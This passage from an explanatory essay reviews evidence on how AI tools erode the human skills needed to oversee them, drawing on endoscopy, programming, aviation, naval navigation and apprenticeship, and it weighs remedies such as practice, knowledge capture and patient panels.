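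That explanation is possible, but the Japanese study was also observational. Although the researchers matched the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics, one group may still have had more cancers to find. The Polish and Japanese results do not necessarily conflict, since three years may be long enough to learn from a tool that is distracting in its first three months.

### Giving up sooner

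Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone had 15 fraction problems. One group could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning for the last three. The control group worked alone throughout. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on results.

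The second experiment repeated the first with an unaided test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension questions. These are the results for the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
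| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. People in the AI group could pass by copying answers, so the rule removed about a quarter of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on the opening test, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

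How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and this subgroup later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group, and those who did not use the AI solved 89 per cent. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to make an effort.

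People do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so this is not deskilling in the usual sense. The control group had just had more practice, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. An overseer who gave up sooner on puzzling cases would do the job worse, but these participants had nothing to lose by skipping a fraction problem. The researchers tested them immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or builds up over months of use.

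### Learning a library without the errors

Shen and Tamkin's experiment deals with never-skilling. The 52 participants could all program in Python, and more than half had at least seven years' coding experience, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

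Keeping the control group away from AI was difficult. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

In the main study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the marks (the paper gives 17 per cent). The AI group was not significantly faster, because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in that group finished both tasks, while four people in the control group did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group ran into more errors and had to solve them.

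They watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
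| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those two may have been unusually curious. Even so, the table suggests that programmers can still learn when AI writes the code if they then work to understand it.

Shen and Tamkin chose questions on debugging, reading code and concepts because they think people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. They did not test supervision itself, for example by having participants review a faulty program written by AI. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, whereas people who use a library for years have more chances to learn it. But the result held at every level of coding experience, so even an expert who can check familiar code may not learn enough about something new to check it.

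### Going along with the machine

An overseer may keep the skill but not use it. For example, the top customer-support agents increasingly accepted AI suggestions that made their work slightly worse.

Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists about polyp-detection software for *When AI Meets Expertise*. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert and said the software made them less afraid of missing something. Mid-career doctors usually searched for polyps themselves and treated the software as a second pair of eyes. Most late-career doctors found it distracting and stopped using it, though some tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. None of the 13 relied on the software alone.

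If that pattern holds generally, the doctors best able to judge the software use it least, and those who rely on it most have had the least practice without it. The interviews are only weak evidence of this, since they record what a few doctors said about themselves. The Polish doctors could not switch the software off when they disliked it, which may be one reason even very experienced doctors seemed to change their habits.

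Deference to the software is hard to notice during a colonoscopy because only one of the software's two kinds of mistake is visible. It can flag a fold of healthy tissue or a bit of bowel content, which a doctor can look at and dismiss. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 such false alarms per colonoscopy. When the software misses a polyp, it gives no alert, and a doctor who has stopped searching independently will miss the polyp too.

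People don't always defer, however. Child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be there on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. But deferring is sometimes right, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm would have done better to follow it. A hospital or court needs people who override the machine when it is wrong, and the number of overrides doesn't show whether they do.

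### Tools that teach, and skills that nobody needs

Some AI tools leave their users better at working without them. After three months with an AI assistant, customer-support agents finished chats faster even when it was down, and the Japanese endoscopists improved in rooms without the software. A tool's design also matters. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. In the same experiment, a version designed to guide students instead of giving them answers did less harm.

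People who learn from a machine may also learn its mistakes, though. Suppose a trainee learns what polyps look like from the growths that software marks, and the software rarely marks flat ones. The trainee may become faster and more accurate overall but still not recognise flat polyps, and so not notice when the software misses one. To oversee the software, the trainee also needs to learn from a source independent of it, such as an experienced colleague or later laboratory results.

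Another reply is that some skills are no longer worth keeping. Accountants don't need to add up columns by hand, and Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of a programming language to matter less. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise compare AI to calculators and autopilots. Bainbridge accepted a version of this for processes that are cheap and simple to shut down. Engineers can make them shut down automatically, so nobody has to know how to rescue them.

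This reply works best when the machine is nearly always right or fails obviously. A calculator with a flat battery shows a blank screen, so its user knows to find another, but a polyp detector that misses a growth looks the same as one that correctly finds nothing. People may also need the old skill to learn a more advanced one. Liu and colleagues point out that students who cannot do fractions will struggle with algebra, so a school can't drop fractions just because a phone can do them. Similarly, a programmer who never learned to debug small programs may have trouble judging the design of a large one.

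### When another AI does the checking

If people are losing the skill to check AI systems, other AI systems might do it instead. They can keep monitoring without the lapses in attention that people have after half an hour, and they can review far more work. Engineers have long used machines to check other machines, and Bainbridge accepted that operators might need "alarms on alarms". In mathematics, a proof checker can verify millions of lines that no human could read, though someone still has to confirm that they prove the intended theorem.

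Most work has no such checker, so the second AI system can be wrong as well. Suppose one system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A second system that catches 90 per cent of the mistakes leaves five. But if both systems learned from similar data, they may fail on the same cases. If the second catches only 30 per cent, 35 mistakes remain. A manager who sees only the corrections would count 45 with the good checker and 15 with the poor one, and might take the lower number to mean that the work had improved.

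A third system could check the second, but it might have the same weakness. To find out what all the systems miss, someone has to check a sample of the cases they passed against a standard independent of them. For polyps, that standard can be a second colonoscopy or a later cancer diagnosis. For code, engineers can plant errors and count how many the checker finds, but they have to know which errors are realistic and important.

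Choosing between research plans is harder because there may be no correct answer to compare with for years. In Baig and colleagues' test, the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers on only 60 per cent of pairs of plans. To find out whether a newer model was good enough to take over, a developer would have to compare its choices with those of people who could still judge the plans themselves. If those people had spent the previous few years approving a model's choices, they might agree closely with the newer model even if its judgement was poor.

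## How organisations can keep the expertise that oversight needs

An organisation that wants people to be able to check its AI systems in five years has to keep some people doing the work now, even where a machine does it faster. Managers can easily overlook this, because a proposal to automate a job usually lists the wages it would save but not the skill it would lose. When the consultancy BCG questioned 70 senior executives, half said they could already see skills declining in their organisations. Those are impressions rather than measurements, and BCG sells advice on such problems. Companies and regulators have several possible remedies, but most are untested and all have drawbacks.

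### Deciding which roles to keep

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure for companies to follow before committing to automate a role. The three work at an AI laboratory of the bank Santander, but their proposal is not the bank's policy. An analyst takes the role through five checks and stops at the first failure. The first check is whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. In the other four, the analyst scores the role between 0 and 1 for the risk to tacit knowledge, to the company's ability to cope with failures, to its position under present and future regulation, and to public trust.

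A score of 0.70 or more is a failure. If the role fails on benefit, tacit knowledge or coping with failures, a person keeps it. If it fails on regulation, AI does the work and a person supervises. If it fails on trust, a person decides with help from AI. The company automates a role only if it passes every check and the weighted average of the four risks is below 0.60.

The score for tacit knowledge is

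risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Codifiability is how far someone could write the work down. Irreversibility is how hard it would be to rebuild the knowledge, and criticality is how much depends on getting the work right. The analyst calculates each from a few facts and ratings. Here are invented ones for an experienced neonatal nurse who watches for sepsis:

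| Part of the score | Facts and ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − codifiability | Expert judgement 5 out of 5; exceptions in 40% of cases; documentation 2 out of 5 | 0.72 |
| Irreversibility | Five years' experience; one year's training; many nurses have the knowledge | 0.44 |
| Criticality | Errors can be critical; four other tasks depend on this one | 0.91 |

The nurse's score is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.69, so the role just passes, and the hospital could automate it if it also passed the remaining checks. But moving a tenth of the total weight from irreversibility to criticality would raise the score to 0.74, and the nurse would keep the job. The nurse would also keep it if the documentation were rated 1 instead of 2, which would raise the score from 0.69 to 0.72.

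The laboratory's staff agreed on the weights among themselves in early 2026, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call them a governance choice that other industries should revisit. They tested how moving the 0.70 threshold would affect four example roles, but did not try other weights in the tacit-knowledge formula. They say that a decision that depends on a single check is robust to changes in the weights. That may be true for their example of senior software architects, who score 0.80, but not for a role as close to the threshold as the nurse's. They also have not measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same ratings. A company determined to cut costs could adjust the weights until the role passed, so they want a named person to approve and sign every change.

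They assume that the risk to tacit knowledge rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. On that assumption, the nurse's role would fail after one year, with a score of 0.72. They would approve automation now and reassess the role when it is forecast to fail. By then, however, the hospital may have moved its nurses to other work and lost their skill, which reassessing the role would not restore.

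The procedure also includes a warning for whole processes, such as approving a loan. The warning applies when AI does at least 80 per cent of the work, measured by time, unless the law requires a person at one of the steps. This exception assumes that the person could take over, but Bainbridge's plant operators lacked the practice to do so even though they had the authority.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the procedure with past automation decisions but have no results yet. For now, it mainly serves to record who judged a role dispensable and why. It requires filling in a form with 40 fields, and the company gives up savings whenever a role fails. A hospital that records decisions and outcomes could replace some of the ratings with a measurement. Repeating the swap test every year would show whether doctors still know something about their patients that is missing from the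 algorithm's data.

### Capturing what experts know

A company can try to record experts' knowledge before they leave, for example by interviewing them about real cases, as Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did with the neonatal nurses. An interviewer can also describe an invented case and change one fact at a time, such as by asking a nurse, "Would you still call the doctor if the baby's temperature were steady?" The answers show which facts matter to the experts, including some they would not have thought to mention.

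Another way is to sit beside experts while they work and note what they look at, in what order, and what they do next. This can reveal shortcuts and workarounds that interviews miss because experts no longer notice them. It also helps check the manual, because what a company has written down can differ widely from what its staff do, as Marx and colleagues point out. Some observers ask experts to think aloud as they work. This gives experts less time to forget or tidy up what they were thinking, but talking may disrupt the skill, just as Polanyi's pianist plays worse when he pays attention to his fingers.

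Observation alone can't show which method an expert uses, because many methods fit the same behaviour, a problem Harry Collins raised about examples. Suppose an observer spends 20 shifts with a nurse who calls the doctor about six babies, all of whom have mottled skin and a rounded belly and look different from the day before. The nurse may call whenever a baby has both signs, or whenever a baby has changed overnight. Both rules fit everything the observer saw, but only the first would lead the nurse to call about a baby who has been mottled and round-bellied since birth. The observer can wait for such a baby, or describe one and ask the nurse what to do. More cases like this rule out more explanations, but some always remain.

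Weber and Taneja designed their AI apprentice with this problem in mind. It first only observes a professional. Next it drafts work that the professional reviews in full, then work that needs approval before it takes effect, and finally it acts alone. It moves up a level in a given skill only if it needs fewer corrections than before and a person authorises the move, and it drops back automatically if quality falls. Corrections should expose any wrong method it has learned. But the number of corrections also falls when a reviewer stops reading carefully, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

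The evidence for this system is thin. In a pilot, the quality score for its answers rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the developers turned a professional's materials into explicit descriptions of method and style. Another language model gave the scores, using criteria from the same process. The pilot used only 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and did not test whether the descriptions would help a human successor.

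Recording what experts know takes time from the people who have the least to spare. Recording a coaching session or a medical consultation also records the client or patient, so the company has to settle their rights first. Experts who expect the recording to replace them have a reason to withhold some of what they know, as some of the laser scientists did with their rivals. Even a complete record would not keep people able to do the work, because they need to practise a skill to keep it.

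### Keeping people in practice

Airlines have had to deal with this problem for decades, since autopilots do most of the flying. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration says pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and that analyses of accidents and incidents have identified fading manual skills as a danger. The agency wants every pilot to be able to fly manually at any time, for a whole flight if necessary.

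The FAA advises airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. It says pilots should fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and the captain should decide when, based on the weather, the traffic and the crew's tiredness and experience. In simulators, it recommends adding surprises, because pilots can rehearse the standard exercises so thoroughly that doing them well is little evidence of general skill. It suggests, for example, a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust, computed steering cues or guidance from air traffic control. Much of the skill is mental, and according to another FAA document, a NASA study concluded that abilities such as navigating and recognising failures erode quickly without practice.

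The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, but asks them to assess carefully when this is safe and to monitor flight data for any increase in deviations from normal precision. Neither agency's advice is binding, although US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off below a certain height.

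The monitoring may discourage the practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines. Respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the data will show them straying outside the limits. Less experienced pilots also practised less than experienced ones. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, said that a senior examiner asked to fly straight and level without automation "had a tough time doing it". An airline that wants pilots to practise probably has to make a sincere promise not to punish small deviations.

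This evidence indicates that manual skills fade and that pilots need them. Airline pilots and others in the industry broadly agree, according to a survey of 5,650 people cited in ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*. But the evidence does not show how many accidents a given amount of practice prevents. The FAA warns airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless they rest on validated scientific evidence, which suggests that it had no such figure to recommend. Manual flying can also increase workload and reduce precision, so pilots are supposed to practise in easy conditions, although conditions in an emergency may be much harder.

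The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then brought it back. Sailors using this method find their position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. GPS is more accurate, and the navy's training programme for university students dropped celestial navigation in 2000. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Naval Academy followed in 2006 but resumed teaching it in the summer of 2015.

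The US Navy brought back training in navigation by the stars partly because an enemy could jam GPS signals, hack them or shoot down the satellites. Ordinary electrical faults could also leave a ship without GPS. Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of the navy's training, gave another reason in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016). He compared an officer who doesn't understand the basics with a driver who follows a car's navigation system to the wrong place. A GPS fault doesn't affect the stars, so an overseer can use them to detect a wrong electronic position as well as to replace it.

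The course was cheap because it was short. Students spent three hours on celestial navigation in the classroom, and nearly 600 of them also encountered it on summer training voyages. Three hours can teach the principles but is hardly enough to train a navigator, and a requirement that exists only on paper may achieve even less. The U.S. Naval Institute published a complaint that the US Coast Guard required crews on its largest ships to stay proficient, yet officers on watch gave most sextants less attention than they got during the annual property inventory.

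The best evidence that the skill can work comes from the USS Essex, an assault ship that sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area during its 2021–22 deployment. The U.S. Navy reports that the crew navigated for six days without GPS or electronic systems. However, an instructor from the navy's navigation course was on board, and one successful voyage does not show how an average crew would cope with an unexpected failure.

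The navy could also get outside help. The captain of the destroyer USS Benfold, who admitted to being "pretty rusty", asked four visiting cadets from the US Merchant Marine Academy to work with the ship's own navigators on a passage from Japan to Guam without GPS. The captain explained in gCaptain that the cadets' academy had never stopped teaching the sextant. If every hospital dropped a skill at the same time, they would have no similar institution to help them relearn it.

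### What practice costs a patient

Marx and colleagues propose a similar practice for AI, called "intentional inefficiency", but have not tested it. A company would occasionally give people tasks that its AI system could do alone, so that they stay able to step in. This might slow a factory's work for an afternoon, but in a hospital it could harm a patient.

Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year with software that marks possible growths. Suppose also that the software raises the doctor's adenoma detection rate by three percentage points. That is about the difference between days with and without the software in the Polish colonoscopy study, although chance could explain it. If the hospital switches the software off for one examination in ten, 50 patients go without it, and on average the doctor misses adenomas in

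50 × 0.03 = 1.5

patients a year whose adenomas the software would have helped to find. Most adenomas never turn into cancer, and a later examination may find the ones that the doctor missed. But one of these patients could develop a cancer that the software would have helped to prevent.

The other 450 patients may benefit if practice makes the doctor better at noticing growths that the software misses. To make up for the 1.5 lost detections, practice would have to raise the detection rate among these patients by

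1.5 / 450 = 0.0033

or a third of a percentage point. In general, if the hospital sets aside a share *s* of examinations for practice and the software adds *g* percentage points, the break-even improvement is *s* × *g* / (1 − *s*). With one examination in five set aside, it would be three-quarters of a point. Nobody has measured how much practice improves detection when the software is back on, so a hospital can't yet say whether it would come out ahead. The calculation also leaves out the value of a practised doctor on the day the software fails.

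When a hospital switches off a helpful tool so that staff can practise, the patients put at risk are not the ones who benefit, even if the total benefit matches the total harm. Teaching hospitals accept a similar trade-off when a trainee operates, but there a senior surgeon is standing by. The hospital should tell patients when the tool will be off and let them refuse. It should also choose the examinations at random, so that the risk doesn't fall mainly on those least likely to object.

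The hospital might avoid most of the loss by changing the order of work. The doctor could search a stretch of bowel first, then look again with the software's marks showing. Every patient would still get the software's help, and the hospital would learn what the doctor and the software had each missed. The examination would take longer, though, and a doctor who knows that help is coming may search less carefully. Doctors could also practise on recorded examinations whose results are known. This carries no risk to patients, but it gives doctors practice only in looking, not in handling the camera.

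### Training successors

New staff have to acquire the skills that experienced staff maintain through practice, and they used to do so largely through work that AI can now do. Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, argue that junior staff doing routine analysis were also learning to judge it, because they saw which recommendations worked and senior colleagues told them where they had gone wrong. They imagine a student who uses AI to assess a vaccination plan. The analysis is clear and well supported, but it overlooks the unreliable local electricity supply, so the vaccines would not stay cold. Someone who has worked on such a programme would probably ask about refrigeration first.

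Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, documented an earlier case of this problem in *Shadow Learning* (2019). He spent two years observing traditional and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so the trainee takes part from the start and gradually does more. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control the instruments alone from a console, so the trainee may spend most of the operation watching.

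Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent, partly by using methods outside the approved training. They specialised in robotic technique early, to the detriment of their general training. They rehearsed with simulators and recordings of operations, and took on robotic work near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy called for more. Beane did not assign trainees to these methods, so the successful ones may have succeeded because they were more determined. The robots were also not AI, since they moved only as the surgeon directed. But their use shows that a machine can block training without taking over the expert's job, by making the beginner's help unnecessary.

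According to MIT Sloan, Beane thinks the usual way of using generative AI adds "rocket fuel" to this threat. He advises managers to put experts and novices in direct contact on real tasks. Even if they have only six hours together, the expert can plan the work so that the novice becomes better able to do it alone. A writer in Fast Company Middle East similarly objects that remedies such as AI-free Fridays and compulsory human sign-offs do nothing to restore the tie between apprentice and mentor. That criticism is fair for beginners, but an experienced pilot may need time at the controls more than a mentor.

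*Don't Let AI Destroy the Skills That Make Your Company Competitive*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kenny and Pogrebna (2026), draws on an Australian telecommunications company, a regional bank in the United States and a British advertising agency. It recommends, among other measures, protecting the settings where staff deliberate together, encouraging apprenticeship, and keeping human judgement visible in dealings with clients. The cases illustrate what managers can do, but three companies without a comparison group can't show that these measures preserve skill. A stronger test would give some teams an apprenticeship scheme and others the usual tools, then compare how well new staff in each group find errors in AI output a year later.

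Apprenticeship costs employers more when AI can do the work that juniors used to learn from. When a junior analyst needed three days to write a report, the client's payment for the report also covered the training. If AI drafts the report in minutes, the employer has to pay for those three days as training, and may lose that investment if the analyst joins a competitor. Each company can save money by hiring people others have trained, but they can't all do so. Professions such as medicine partly avoid this problem by requiring supervised practice before anyone can qualify, and other fields that rely on human overseers might have to do the same.

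### Keeping affected people involved

A well-practised doctor can notice that software has missed a growth, but may not know that patients find the software's letters frightening or can't reach the clinic it sends them to. Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, propose a framework for bringing such knowledge into the development of AI systems. They recommend involving people with relevant lived experience at each stage:

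- **Defining the problem.** Workshops with the people affected can show whether developers are solving the right problem. Tools that look for signs of depression in social media posts, for example, have misread the language of LGBTQ+ and neurodivergent users.
- **Collecting and labelling data.** People who know a community can point out what is missing and correct labels that outsiders get wrong. In the Masakhane project, native speakers of African languages annotate and check the data.
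- **Designing the model.** Users' accounts of being excluded or misunderstood can help developers decide what "fair" or "accurate" should mean in a particular setting.
- **Testing.** A varied group of users can expose faults that an average score hides. Speech recognition systems turned out to perform significantly worse for Black speakers.
- **Monitoring after release.** Diaries and reporting tools let people describe harms that technical measurements miss.

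Much of what people would contribute is unrecorded information that developers can get by asking. Asking requires paying participants, delays the work, and puts a strain on people who have to describe painful experiences again and again.

Gautam and colleagues illustrate the framework with existing studies by other researchers, which support it only weakly. In one, a program graded students' explanations of computer code in a 600-student course at the University of Illinois. Students who received a positive overall result were less likely to read the detailed feedback. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the designers had left out students' experience, but the study tested the effects of grading errors, not whether consulting students would have prevented them.

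Gautam and colleagues also present AMIE, a language model that conducts medical consultations, as a good example of how to include patients' experience. Specialist doctors rated it above primary care doctors on 28 of 32 measures, and actors playing patients did so on 24 of 26. The developers also trained AMIE partly on simulated consultations. Actors can judge whether a doctor seems kind, but they do not have to live with the diagnosis, so the test has some of the same weakness as a poll of simulated mothers.

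Most of the framework's steps also let people inform developers without giving them a say in the outcome. A standing panel could give them that say, which simulations and surveys do not. A hospital might draw 12 members at random from parents whose babies had been on its ward, pay them, and replace a third each year so that they don't become part of the management. The panel would see how often the AI system was wrong and for which families. It could decide which uses were unacceptable, demand explanations, and suspend the system until the hospital answered.

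Patients already hold formal power in some organisations outside AI. Community health centres in the United States that receive federal grants must generally have a governing board with a majority of patients, and the board approves the budget and appoints the director. This example does not show that a panel would oversee an AI system well, and nobody seems to have tested whether panels with power over AI systems catch more harms than panels that only advise.

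A panel of 12 parents cannot replace practised experts, because its members would be no more likely than other parents to notice a missed infection. A panel with a veto could also do harm. Parents who dislike constant monitoring might reject a device like the heart-rate monitor that reduced deaths among premature babies. A hospital could require the panel to hear the medical evidence first, or limit its veto to matters such as privacy and how staff tell families about results. Either rule would make a harmful veto less likely, but would also give some of the decision back to people who have never had a baby in an incubator.
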